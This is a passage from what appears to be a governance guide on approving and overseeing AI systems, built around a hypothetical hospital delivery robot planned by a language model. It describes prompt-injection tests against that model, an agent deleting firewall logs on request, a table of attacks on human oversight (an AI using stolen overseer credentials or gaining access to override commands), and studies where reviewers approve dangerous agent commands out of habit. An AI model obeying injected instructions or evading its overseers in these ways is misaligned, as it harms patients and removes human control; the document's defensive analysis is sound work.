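The boundary of the high-impact tier was still moving later in 2026. The memo presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, but in August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the tier (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)). In September the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to improve how it classifies its high-impact uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another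 push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

The hospital robot could be missed because of the same gap. An official could argue that the language model only proposes a route, while the robot's speed limiter and obstacle sensors decide how it moves. Even if that is true, someone who could change the robot's software could still use it to injure people. The robot rates high on all five factors, and these do not depend on how much weight anyone gives to the model's output, so they would put it in the top tier either way.

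### What the reviewer receives

For a full review, the system owner puts together a file of evidence. The file should include results from a *red team*, people who try to defeat the system as attackers would.

| Item | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attacks the team considered, and its response to each | That the team thought of every serious attack |
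| Architecture diagram | What connects to what | That anyone built the system as drawn |
| Component list | Whether the system contains parts with published vulnerabilities | Unpublished flaws, or how someone trained a cloud model |
| Supplier assurances | What the supplier promises, or what a certifier checked | That the check covered the part the buyer depends on |
| Test results | That one version passed certain tests | How the next version will behave |
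| Red-team results | Which attacks worked | That other attacks will fail |
| Patch plan | Who will install updates, and how soon | That the supplier will keep producing them |
| Stop procedure | That staff stopped the system in a drill | That staff will notice an attack in time |

Component lists are easy to overrate. A list would not have revealed the flaw in Aethon's hospital robots, because the faulty checks were in Aethon's own server software. Lists also don't show what each component is permitted to do. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe one scenario in which a customer-support agent relies on another company's scheduling component. The component would appear on a list, but nobody has examined its permissions, and an attacker who breaks into it can use the agent's access to customer accounts.

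Supplier assurances have a similar limit, as DJI's three certificates showed, so the reviewer should ask for the certifier's full report.

Tests of a cloud model are weaker still, because the buyer cannot inspect the model itself. M-25-21 allows an agency without access to a system's code, model or data to test it by sending queries and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and receiving the results. The hospital could do either with its language model, but a passed test would rule out only the problems it covered.

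It helps if the reviewer rechecks some of the evidence in person. Watching a night-shift porter stop the robot takes five minutes and is better evidence than a signed procedure. The reviewer's report should list anything missing from the file, because otherwise the approving official would accept a risk that nobody has examined.

### The four decisions

The approving official can approve the system, approve it with conditions, allow a limited pilot, or refuse.

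Outright approval suits systems whose remaining risks are small and well understood. If approval is conditional, the team should meet any condition that protects against serious harm before launch, because a condition such as "add a second login factor by June" is easy to postpone once the system is running and people depend on it. Every later condition needs an owner, a date and a consequence for missing it, such as the loss of the system's credentials.

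A pilot makes sense when the official cannot judge the risk without seeing the system in use, and when limits on people, places, actions and time can keep the harm small. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. Participants should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The exemption is reasonable for an experiment, but it could cover a lot of activity, since nearly 60% of the federal AI uses whose stage is known are pilots or have not launched, according to Brookings. A pilot therefore needs a date on which it stops unless someone approves the full system.

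A refusal should include the reasons for it and what would change the decision. Otherwise the team may resubmit the same design under another name or stop asking for approval.

#### Writing down the risk

If the official approves the system, the record should name the system and its version, the permitted uses and places, the conditions, the expiry date and the events that would end the approval early. It should also describe the residual risk in words that someone outside security can understand, including who could get hurt, how, and why the official thought this unlikely. A successor can later check that description against what happened, but can't do so with only a rating such as "medium".

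An expiry date means someone has to decide again. Without one, the approval lasts until somebody objects, and AISI's experience with internet access shows how long an old decision can stay in force. The date should be earlier for systems that change quickly or that the official understands less well.

Sometimes a team cannot meet a requirement, so an organisation needs a way to grant exceptions openly. The federal waiver is a fairly good model. A chief AI officer can waive one of the minimum practices for a particular system by giving a written reason based on a risk assessment. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary.

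Under M-25-21, the officer who grants exceptions is also responsible for promoting AI adoption, and the permitted reasons include an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This is a weakness, and security exceptions would be safer if someone with no adoption target decided on them.

### Authorisation to operate

The US government also has a much older process for approving the security of its computer systems. M-25-21 leaves it in place, so an official's acceptance of an AI system's risk does not replace the authorisation to operate. The process follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps:

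1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns roles and works out which protections the system can share with others, such as the locks on a data centre.
2. **Categorise.** The system owner rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system.
3. **Select.** The team takes NIST's standard set of security controls for that level and adapts it to the system.
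4. **Implement.** The team puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
5. **Assess.** An assessor tests whether the controls work. The team lists the weaknesses it has not yet fixed, with a deadline for each.
6. **Authorise.** A senior official reads the plan, the assessment and the list of weaknesses, and then accepts the risk or refuses.
7. **Monitor.** The team tracks changes and new threats and reports them to the official.

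The delivery robot would probably be rated high at the second step, because tampering with its route could injure a patient. The whole system would get that rating, even if its delivery records were not very sensitive.

The team has to document how it meets each control in NIST's standard set or explain why the control does not apply. The set has 149 controls and enhancements for a low-impact system, 287 for a moderate one and 370 for a high one. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said at an event in April 2026 that people often complain that purchasing and security processes take too long and leave agencies with outdated technology. FedScoop's account of his remarks gives no figure for the delays. A month's wait matters much more for a two-week experiment than for a payroll system that will run for ten years.

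A team that first thinks about security at the fifth step will spend months on repairs and blame the process for them, so the delay does not show that the checks are useless.

#### Continuous authorisation

Agencies traditionally repeated the whole process every three years. Under continuous authorisation, the official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its system, and the team can then release changes within agreed limits without applying again. The US Defense Department's version, set out in February 2022, requires a team to monitor its controls continuously, defend the system actively and secure its software supply chain. Memo M-25-21 required agencies to bring their security policies, including those on continuous authorisation for AI, into line with it.

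This suits AI systems in one way, because they change far more often than every three years. But automatic checks work best for simple facts, such as whether a server has its latest patch. They would probably not detect that a new version of the hospital's language model had started to follow instructions on wall signs. Continuous authorisation therefore needs a list of changes that a person must always review, including a new model or a new kind of input.

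#### NIST's controls for AI

NIST's standard controls barely cover prompt injection or model theft, so NIST is writing *overlays*, which adapt the controls to particular kinds of system. It plans five, for language model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

NIST aimed to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), listed nothing newer than this outline when NIST updated it on October 20, 2026. The update renamed the project because an executive order had required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

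None of the five overlays is for robots. The single-agent overlay would come closest to the hospital's system, but the project is about protecting information and its users, so the hospital would still need a separate analysis of how the robot could hurt someone.

### Staged permission in Utah

An official can also grant permission in stages, with closer supervision at the start. Utah is doing this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and after that checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments.

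The permission granted in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months from the day the service opens and covers only what the company described in its proposal. The agreement states that Utah is not endorsing or approving the company's use of AI. The state is only relaxing certain rules, and patients harmed by the system can still seek compensation under the laws that remain in force.

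What each stage can establish depends on how many patients it covers. Suppose the physician finds no wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^100, which is 5% when *p* is about 3%. This result is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%. After 500 patients with no errors found, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the physician catches every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

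But these checks are clinical oversight and are poorly suited to detecting attacks. Attackers do not behave like random patients, so testing on 500 honest people with acne will not show what happens when someone uploads a doctored photograph or breaks into the server and changes the list of treatments. Sampling is also a poor way to catch a single attack. In Utah's earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A 10% sample would miss a single tampered prescription nine times out of ten.

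The Doctronic pilot also shows what can happen when experts object late. The pilot began in January 2026. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the board's letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), in which the state promised to try to address their concerns. Whoever was right, the objection would have been more useful if it had been on file before the state made its decision.

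### Deciding on the hospital robot

The hospital's robot could injure patients, open doors and reveal what staff say about patients. Because these risks extend beyond the logistics department, the hospital's chief operating officer decides whether to approve it. The file is in good order except for one threat that the team could not remove. Someone who took over the supplier's maintenance account could still disable the robot's speed limit.

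There is a respectable case for refusing. Porters already carry the samples, and the hospital would be accepting a small chance of a death in return for saving them some walking. On the other hand, the hospital can keep the maintenance connection closed almost all the time, and it cannot learn how the robot copes with crowded corridors without trying it. The official allows a limited pilot from February 1 to July 31, 2027, with these conditions:

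- Two robots carry laboratory samples between the laboratory and two wards. The server rejects requests for any other door, including the pharmacy's.
- The robots pass every test in the threat model's table of requirements before the first delivery, and the server keeps a protected record of all requests, plans and commands.
- The supplier can connect only when a robot is parked in a locked room and a member of staff has opened the session. Afterwards, staff send the robot at full speed towards a dummy to check that it still slows down and stops.
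- A dispatcher approves every plan for the first 100 deliveries. The system owner reviews all plans daily up to the 500th delivery and then checks a weekly sample. Before each step, the security reviewer spends a day trying to trick the robot.
- The approval ends early if the supplier replaces the language model or gives it a new source of input, such as the camera.

The last two conditions are there partly because clean runs prove little. If the robots make 40 deliveries a day, a 3% error rate would mean more than one bad plan a day, and a 0.6% rate would mean about one every four days. The official can relax the human checks only because the server and the robot's own limits should stop most bad plans from doing harm.

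An attacker could also get past the dummy test with software that behaves well for a week and then ignores the speed limit. The official therefore signs this statement: "Someone who takes over the supplier's maintenance account could make a robot hit a patient at full speed, and the patient could die. I think this is very unlikely during the pilot, because the connection is normally closed. I accept this risk until July 31, 2027."

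On that day, staff park the robots so that neither stops in a lift, the robots' credentials expire, and porters carry the samples again. If by then the supplier can offer a safety controller that needs a physical key, the official can consider the robots for regular use. If not, the official may allow one more six-month pilot but not a third, because by then the hospital would have a permanent service that nobody had approved.

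## Oversight after approval

An approval covers one version of a system, doing one job in one place. Any of these can change without anyone deciding it should, so the organisation has to keep checking that the approval still applies.

### Why approvals go out of date

Suppliers replace models, and two models that do the same job can differ greatly in how easily an attacker fools them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which an outside company tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models. With the usual safeguards turned off, about 19% of the attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic paid for the test and had an interest in the result. Even if the real gap were a tenth as large, a customer whose supplier switched from one model to the other would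 face a very different risk.

Permissions accumulate because people request them one at a time, each for a good reason, and nobody asks to have any removed. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that some systems check an agent's permissions only at startup, so an attacker can keep using access that the organisation would no longer grant. Researchers also publish flaws in components that had none on record at the time of review.

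People can start using a system in new ways without any technical change. If nurses notice that the hospital robot is faster than a porter, one of them may put a bag of blood in the drawer beside the laboratory samples. The server's logs would look normal, even though the official never considered what happens if blood arrives late.

The criteria for when to re-evaluate a deployed AI system remain an open question, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants also said it was hard to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases.

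### Which changes need a new review

An organisation can sort changes into three levels of review. In a full review, the team repeats the whole approval process. In a partial review, it updates the affected part of the threat model, repeats the tests whose results the change could have affected, and takes the results to the approving official. For the smallest changes, the system owner only records what changed and when.

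| Change | Level | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patch with no new features or access | Record | Did it install correctly? |
| New model from the same provider | Partial | Do the system's limits still hold if the model behaves differently? |
| New supplier | Full | Which of the old supplier's assurances no longer apply? |
| New tool or data source | Partial, or full if it raises the risk tier | What can the system now do, and who can give it instructions? |
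| New location | Record if the people, layout and network are similar; otherwise partial | Who can reach the system, and whom could it hurt? |
| Wider autonomy | Full, unless the approval already planned for it | What happens when nobody checks an action first? |
| Security incident, here or in a similar system elsewhere | Partial, or full if the threat model missed the attack | Could it happen here, or happen again? |

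The security reviewer should confirm the level, as with the original risk tier. Approvals expire partly because many minor changes can add up to a completely different system.

FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies, announced in February that suppliers could notify agencies of changes to a service and would no longer have to ask permission (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), suppliers must announce a "transformative" change at least 30 business days ahead, but they have until 10 business days after finishing an "adaptive" one to report it. Routine maintenance needs no notice.

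Adding a model to an approved AI service counts as adaptive if it does not expose government data to new services. An agency could therefore be using a new model for ten working days before hearing about the change. That delay may be acceptable if the main worry is where the data goes, but the hospital's robots would make about 400 deliveries in that time.

ETSI's standard for AI security suits the hospital better. It requires operators to tell users before updating a model, and says developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Developers should also help operators evaluate changes, for example by giving them early access to the new model. Because the standard is voluntary, a buyer needs to write these duties into the contract. A buyer can also send the same twenty requests to the system every morning and compare the answers. A model's answers vary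 anyway, so this would reveal only large unannounced changes.

Urgent patches need an exception to the review process, which could otherwise leave a system open to an attack that the supplier already knows how to stop. In an emergency, FedRAMP lets suppliers make even transformative changes before completing the notices and assessment.

### Logs, and the people who read them

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs patches and can change files throughout a company. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

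If the log records only that the update agent deleted some files, an investigator will see an authorised agent using its normal access. The entry also has to identify who or what started the action, which could be a person, another agent or a schedule. When a hospital robot sets off at 6 a.m., the log should show whether it was following the delivery schedule or responding to somebody who spoke to it. It should also record the model's version, the plan, and whether the server allowed each step. The agencies advise giving every agent its own identity, preventing agents from writing to the logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

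ETSI's standard requires operators to log what the system and its users do ("shall"), but only recommends that they analyse the logs ("should"). An organisation could therefore meet every requirement on logs and still learn of an attack only when somebody complains.

One participant in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly. Others asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the results. Each alert therefore needs a named reader and a first step. The hospital might start with four:

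- If the model asks for a door outside the pilot, the dispatcher parks the robot and calls the security reviewer.
- If someone tries to open a maintenance connection outside a session, the network manager blocks the account.
- If a robot exceeds its speed limit, the dispatcher stops both robots.
- If a robot's log entries stop arriving, the dispatcher parks that robot, because an intruder may have switched off the logging.

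Collecting more data does not always help, because agents can produce logs so long and repetitive that readers struggle to find anything in them. The hospital's logs will also contain things that staff said about patients, so the hospital should restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Patches and permissions

The system owner needs to know when the supplier will stop providing security updates, and the approval should not run past that date unless the official explicitly accepts the risk. This matters more for robots than for most software, because a robot's motors may work for years after the updates stop. The owner can then replace the robot's computer, isolate the robot from the network or retire it. Isolation would not work for the hospital's robots, which need the cloud model to plan.

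Permissions also need a regular review. The reviewer can list everything the system can reach and when it last used each permission, then remove whatever it has not used for three months. The owner has to justify the rest. This works better than asking whether anyone objects to a permission, because people rarely object to access that has caused no trouble. (Emergency functions are an exception, since a good one may go unused for years.)

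ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running, rechecking permissions at each request, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions.

### Stopping a system safely

Ending an agent's program may not stop its work. The agent may have started other agents, placed jobs in a queue or scheduled an action for the next day. Whoever stops it also has to cancel all of these and revoke the credentials they use. An agent can also leave a task half done, for example by cancelling an old supplier's contract before it has signed the new one. The log should let people find such tasks and finish or reverse them.

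Stopping a machine can itself hurt someone. An emergency stop either cuts power to the motors immediately, or brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power. An arm that loses power immediately may drop its load if its gripper needs power to hold on. A controlled stop takes longer and depends on more working parts. Either kind can leave a person's hand trapped under an arm, so the staff nearby need to know how to move the arm. Resetting the stop button should not by itself restart the machine.

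A hospital robot needs two controls, because if it stops in a lift or across a doorway it could delay a patient being moved in a bed. The red button on the robot stops it immediately and is for when its movement endangers someone. Otherwise, the dispatcher uses the "park" command, which makes the robot leave any lift and wait in the nearest bay. If an attacker may control the robot's software, staff should use the button, because the park command may not work.

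In an ordinary shutdown, the dispatcher parks the robots before the network manager revokes the server's access to the lifts, because without that access a robot inside a lift can't signal the doors to open. If the server is under attack, the manager should revoke access immediately and send a porter to any lift with a robot inside.

### Rehearsing an incident

ETSI's standard requires operators to create, test and maintain plans for managing an incident and recovering from it. For the hospital, a workable plan has six steps:

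1. Stop or park the robots.
2. Copy the logs to a place that the attacker cannot reach.
3. Revoke the credentials that the attacker may have.
4. Tell the supplier, anyone the incident may have harmed and, where the law requires it, the authorities. Some legal deadlines are only 24 hours.
5. Restore a version of the system that staff know to be sound.
6. Have the approving official decide whether the robots may run again.

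The fifth step is difficult with a cloud model. The hospital can restore its own server from a backup, but it cannot restore an old model that the provider has withdrawn. Porters are the reliable fallback, so the hospital needs enough of them to carry the samples for a few days.

A rehearsal should happen at an inconvenient time. For example, the exercise leader might tell the dispatcher at two in the morning that a robot has gone to the wrong floor and is not responding. The team may find that the supplier's emergency number reaches an answering machine, or that the only person who can revoke a key is asleep. Such problems are easy to fix after an exercise but could cause serious damage if the team first discovers them during an attack.

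### Retiring a system

ETSI's standard requires an organisation retiring an AI system to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The provision does not mention credentials, which can be more dangerous because they still grant access after the system is gone.

For the hospital, the credentials include each robot's Wi-Fi access, the server's account with the lift controller, the supplier's maintenance account and the key to the language model. The data includes delivery records, overheard speech and a map of the building. The supplier also has copies, as perhaps does the model's provider. If the hospital sells a robot without erasing it, the buyer may get the map. The hospital may have to keep some logs for legal reasons, and should move them off the system before erasing it. The system's entry in the register should stay open until the shutdown is finished, because it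 lists what staff have to switch off.

### Attacks on the people who oversee the system

Many of these protections depend on a person who watches the system and can intervene, which makes that person a worthwhile target for attackers. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) models the threats to human oversight. Most of its authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

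The paper treats oversight as if it were a computer application. Its diagram shows the AI system and its users, the overseers, the software the overseers work with, their managers and an external advisory board. The overseers count as a process because they do part of the work. The list of things to protect includes confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as four conditions for effective oversight identified in earlier research. Overseers must understand the system well enough, have the power to intervene, control their own actions, and intend to do the job properly.

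The authors then go through STRIDE:

| Category | Example of an attack on oversight |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker, or the AI agent itself, logs in with an overseer's stolen credentials |
| Tampering | Prompt injection or poisoned training data changes the AI, so the overseers no longer understand how it behaves |
| Repudiation | Someone bribes or threatens an overseer, who then hides the forbidden action by altering the logs |
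| Information disclosure | An attacker intercepts the data that passes between the AI and the overseers |
| Denial of service | An attacker floods the overseers' software or network, so they cannot see what is happening or intervene |
| Elevation of privilege | The AI gains enough access to override the overseers' commands |

An appendix applies the method to an AI system that helps eye doctors read retinal scans. In one attack that requires no skill with AI, a patient left alone in the consulting room plugs a device that looks like a USB stick into the doctor's computer. The device then types commands as if it were a keyboard.

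Ditz and colleagues suggest intrusion detection, encryption, defences against network flooding, better information about the system's components, red teaming, and training overseers to resist deception, threats and bribes. They call this a minimal set and did not test it. Most of it is ordinary good security practice, and training seems a weak defence against bribery. Requiring two people to approve the few actions that could do the most harm would probably help more, because an attacker would then have to steal two logins or bribe two people.

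The paper is most useful as a reminder to include the overseer in the threat model. The hospital's threat model omits the dispatcher, who approves the robots' plans during the pilot. An attacker could steal the dispatcher's password and approve a bad plan, alter the dispatcher's screen to make a bad plan look harmless, or send the dispatcher so many harmless requests that a harmful one gets through.

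### Approval by habit

Overseers can fail without any attack, because people who approve similar requests all day tend to stop reading them. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness.

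In an experiment, Anthropic used a research company to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

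Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default, so it had a reason to want the humans to do badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People guarding their own files might do considerably better than 13.6%, but they would be unlikely to do well after fifty requests.

Studies of ordinary use have had similar findings. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who review code written by AI agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The paper cannot rule out that reviewers had correctly learned that the code was good, but considers the drop in effort larger than justified trust would explain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the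 agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to make a decision. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could do anything.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that overseers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the system's work, and that these problems can go unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. An organisation therefore cannot rely on accidents to find out that its reviewers have stopped checking.

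#### Keeping human checks effective

The simplest improvement is to ask people for approval less often. Software can enforce fixed rules and handle routine cases, leaving people to judge actions that are hard to reverse or could do serious harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Automatic checks cannot fully replace human review. The one Anthropic tested let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

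Requests should also describe the effect of an action in plain words. "Open the pharmacy door, with no approved delivery" is much easier to refuse than a line of code containing a door number. It may also help to show people a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than danger, but they show that people are reading the plans.

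The organisation can also test whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, and a hospital could put bad test plans on the dispatcher's screen, with software that prevents any robot from carrying them out. Ten test plans would expose a dispatcher who approves everything. They would not prove that a dispatcher is reliable, because someone who misses a quarter of all bad plans still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The hospital therefore has to keep testing for as long as it relies on the dispatcher.

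### A new model in month four

The hospital's pilot began in February 2027. On May 3, the robots' supplier writes that the language model's provider will withdraw the current model on May 31 and that the provider's newer model will replace it. Under the pilot's conditions, the approval ends when the supplier makes the switch. Only the hospital's chief operating officer can decide whether the robots run on the model the supplier chooses to offer.

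The security reviewer requires a partial review, because the provider, the deliveries and the permissions stay the same. But the new model can interpret images and look things up on the internet, which the old one could not. Either ability would give strangers a new way to send it instructions, and the threat model assumed it had neither. The supplier agrees in writing to send the model only text and to keep its internet access off. If the supplier had refused, the hospital would have needed a full review.

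The supplier gives the hospital early access to the new model, so the tests run while the robots still use the old one. Both the robot and these results are invented.

| Test | Repeat it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give the server bad plans directly | Yes, because the new model may write plans differently | One failure |
| Send the new model 500 requests from the pilot's logs | Yes | No dangerous plans, but 11 pointless detours |
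| Try 200 prompt injections | Yes | The new model obeys 14; the old one obeyed 6 |
| Disconnect the model during a delivery | Yes | The robot leaves the lift and parks |
| Send the robot at full speed towards a dummy | Yes, after the supplier's maintenance session | The robot stops |
| Replay an old movement command | No, because the model plays no part | Not applicable |
| Talk beside the robot without pressing the microphone button | No, for the same reason | Not applicable |

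The failure is in the hospital's own server software, which should allow a robot to hold only one lift at a time but checks only the first lift named in each step of a plan. The old model never named more than one lift in a step, but the new model sometimes writes "call lift B and lift C", and the server calls both. The flaw has been there since February, and the earlier tests missed it because the testers wrote their bad plans in the old model's style. The programmers correct the check in four days and rerun all the server tests.

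The difference between 14 and 6 successful injections could be due to chance, but it would be unwise to assume so. The server stopped all 14 from opening a forbidden door or calling an extra lift. A few would still have sent a robot on an unnecessary trip, which might have delayed a sample.

The system owner puts the results in the file, and the chief operating officer approves the new model with a new statement of the remaining risk: "A visitor may be able to send a robot to the wrong ward, and a patient's test result could be late. Staff will send urgent samples with a porter." The end date stays at July 31, so that changing the model does not extend the pilot.

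The human checks also start over, and the dispatcher approves every plan for the first 100 deliveries. The security reviewer puts ten fake plans among them, and the dispatcher catches nine. The tenth includes "door L2-14", and the screen doesn't show that this is the pharmacy. The programmers replace the door numbers with names before the dispatcher stops checking every plan.

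## Whether compulsory review improves security

An organisation can require every team to have a threat model, which the team may write itself, or require someone outside the team to approve a system before anyone uses it. Researchers have measured the effects of threat modelling in one large organisation, but only with volunteers. The main research on outside approval covers ordinary software and measures how quickly and reliably teams release updates, not how secure the software is.

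### Threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command

New York City Cyber Command defends the computers of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of its 67 staff, none of whom had practised it before, and they describe the results in *The Battle for New York*.

Each volunteer took a one-hour class and then had an hour to apply the method to their own job. They picked the asset that everything else in their work depended on, listed what it needed to keep working, asked what could take each of those away, and planned defences. They took 37 minutes on average and proposed 147 protections in total. The volunteers said that 33% of the protections were new, 31% would improve existing measures, and the rest were already in place. Two of Cyber Command's leaders thought 24 of the 25 plans were at least somewhat likely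 to deal with the threats the volunteers had named, but considered only 16 detailed enough to carry out.

Over the next 120 days, Cyber Command put many of the ideas into practice, and the researchers could measure the results of three:

- Staff added a second login factor to 80 accounts. Someone abroad then tried to break into seven accounts with special privileges. The second factor stopped the attacker at five of them, and a limit on password attempts protected the other two.
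- Staff installed monitoring software on 1,331 computers that nobody had been watching. It detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- In a 24-hour trial, 17 outside security researchers looked for flaws in a public web server and found three that Cyber Command had not known about.

The five accounts are the best evidence of a benefit. The attacker had apparently already got past the password, so the break-ins would probably have succeeded without the second factor. The 541 attempts are weaker evidence, because monitoring software detects attempts almost anywhere and nobody knows how many of these would have worked. There was also no comparison group, and a second login factor is so standard that Cyber Command might have introduced it that year anyway.

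The study does not fully support either side of the argument about compulsion. Cyber Command already followed several compulsory standards, including a one-time accreditation for new technology, but these had not led it to protect the accounts. Thirteen of the 25 volunteers were unsure which policies or programmes applied. Two hours with willing staff achieved what these standards had not. But managers also supported the resulting ideas, which would have stopped no attacks if nobody had carried them out. Staff put the most urgent ones on a board in the main meeting room and worked through them in two-week periods, while leaders tracked progress.

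People who volunteer for threat modelling classes also protect only the systems they work on. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *The Smart City Security Imperative*, New York's agencies had been connecting devices to the city's networks without any vetting, and the city did not know how many devices there were. The best argument for compulsory review is that the people who would benefit most from threat modelling may never sign up for a class.

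### What happened when US hospitals had to analyse their risks

No published study seems to compare security before and after the FDA's security rules for medical devices or UN Regulation 155 for cars. Such a study would be hard to do because a rule that makes companies look for flaws will at first increase the number of known flaws. The closest substitute comes from American healthcare, where the law has long required organisations to analyse the risks to patients' data.

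Many healthcare providers did not carry out the security risk analysis that the law required. In a survey reported by American Medical News (2010), 33% of medical practices and 14% of respondents from hospitals said they conducted none. The government was by then offering payments to providers that made "meaningful use" of electronic records, and a security risk analysis was one of the conditions. CMS, the agency that runs the public insurance programme Medicare, pointed out that this condition added nothing to the existing legal duty. However, providers now had to declare that they had met it in order to receive the payments.

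Researchers later matched hospitals that had made the declaration with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how their data breaches changed. Breaches by outsiders fell at first but did not fall further the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Deliberate breaches by staff showed no link to the declaration. These benefits are modest, and some may not come from the risk analysis, because the declaration also covered many other conditions on the use of electronic records.

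Some of the declarations were also false. Chambers' *Providers attesting to their compliance with meaningful use* warns that the government had begun telling providers they had not met the security requirement, and that it regarded the payments to them as improper. So people will make false declarations even when a government can ask for its money back. However, the government did check the declarations, which does not happen with most internal policies.

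Compulsion seems to help organisations with weak security more than those with strong security. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, analysed data from 243 hospitals and found that compliance had no effect on security in those with mature security operations. Kroll's *IT Security Planning Should Be a Top 2014 Healthcare Resolution* reports that Kwon and Johnson also found that compliance improved protection among the worst hospitals. A minimum standard would be expected to have this effect, since it changes little for organisations already above it. An organisation like the university in Tallinn, where nobody had written a threat model for any of the three robots, would probably gain more from a rule than a bank with a large security department.

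Results from other hospital studies are mixed. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes research on 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested in security before a breach had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. Outside pressure reduced the benefit of investing early, which suggests that hospitals spend money better when they choose to spend it. It could also mean that hospitals that invest by choice are better run in general.

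Yet outside rules helped in a study summarised by Temple University (2025). Hospitals that joined networks for exchanging patient records had a 35% lower risk of a breach, because they invested more in security after joining. The effect was larger where the network had strong governance and the state had its own security laws.

All these studies count breaches, which is a poor measure of security. Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) reports that hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches, contrary to the researchers' predictions. The systems may have been useless, or hospitals with better monitoring may have noticed breaches that others missed.

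### The case for relying on developers' own motivation

Most of the 13 practitioners interviewed by Verreydt and colleagues wanted development teams to take up threat modelling voluntarily. One said that people who are forced to do it "naturally lose enthusiasm". Another predicted that under compliance requirements teams "will just not write stuff down anymore". If that is right, a requirement could make security worse, because reviewers would not see threats that teams knew about but left unrecorded. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) gives a fuller account of the same interviews.

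The practitioners valued threat modelling both for the threats it found and for teaching developers to think about attackers. Someone who copies last year's document to satisfy a policy does not learn to think this way. Voluntary threat modelling had also produced results. In one case, work done during a purchase later prevented a ransomware attack.

However, these organisations rarely made threat modelling compulsory, so the interviewees were largely predicting the effects of a requirement they had seldom tried. Most interviewees also advocated threat modelling, and the study's sponsor had supplied the contacts. No interviewee came from an organisation that had tried threat modelling and abandoned it.

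The voluntary approach also had problems. Teams did not update their threat models often, and whether anyone fixed the problems depended largely on the team and on the product owner, who sets its priorities. Penetration testers tended to rediscover flaws that a team had already listed but not fixed. Practitioners said that teams were especially likely to ignore the results when a policy had forced them to do threat modelling, but this clearly happened without a policy too. The practitioners also could not show that their own approach worked, and one called threat modelling "an article of faith".

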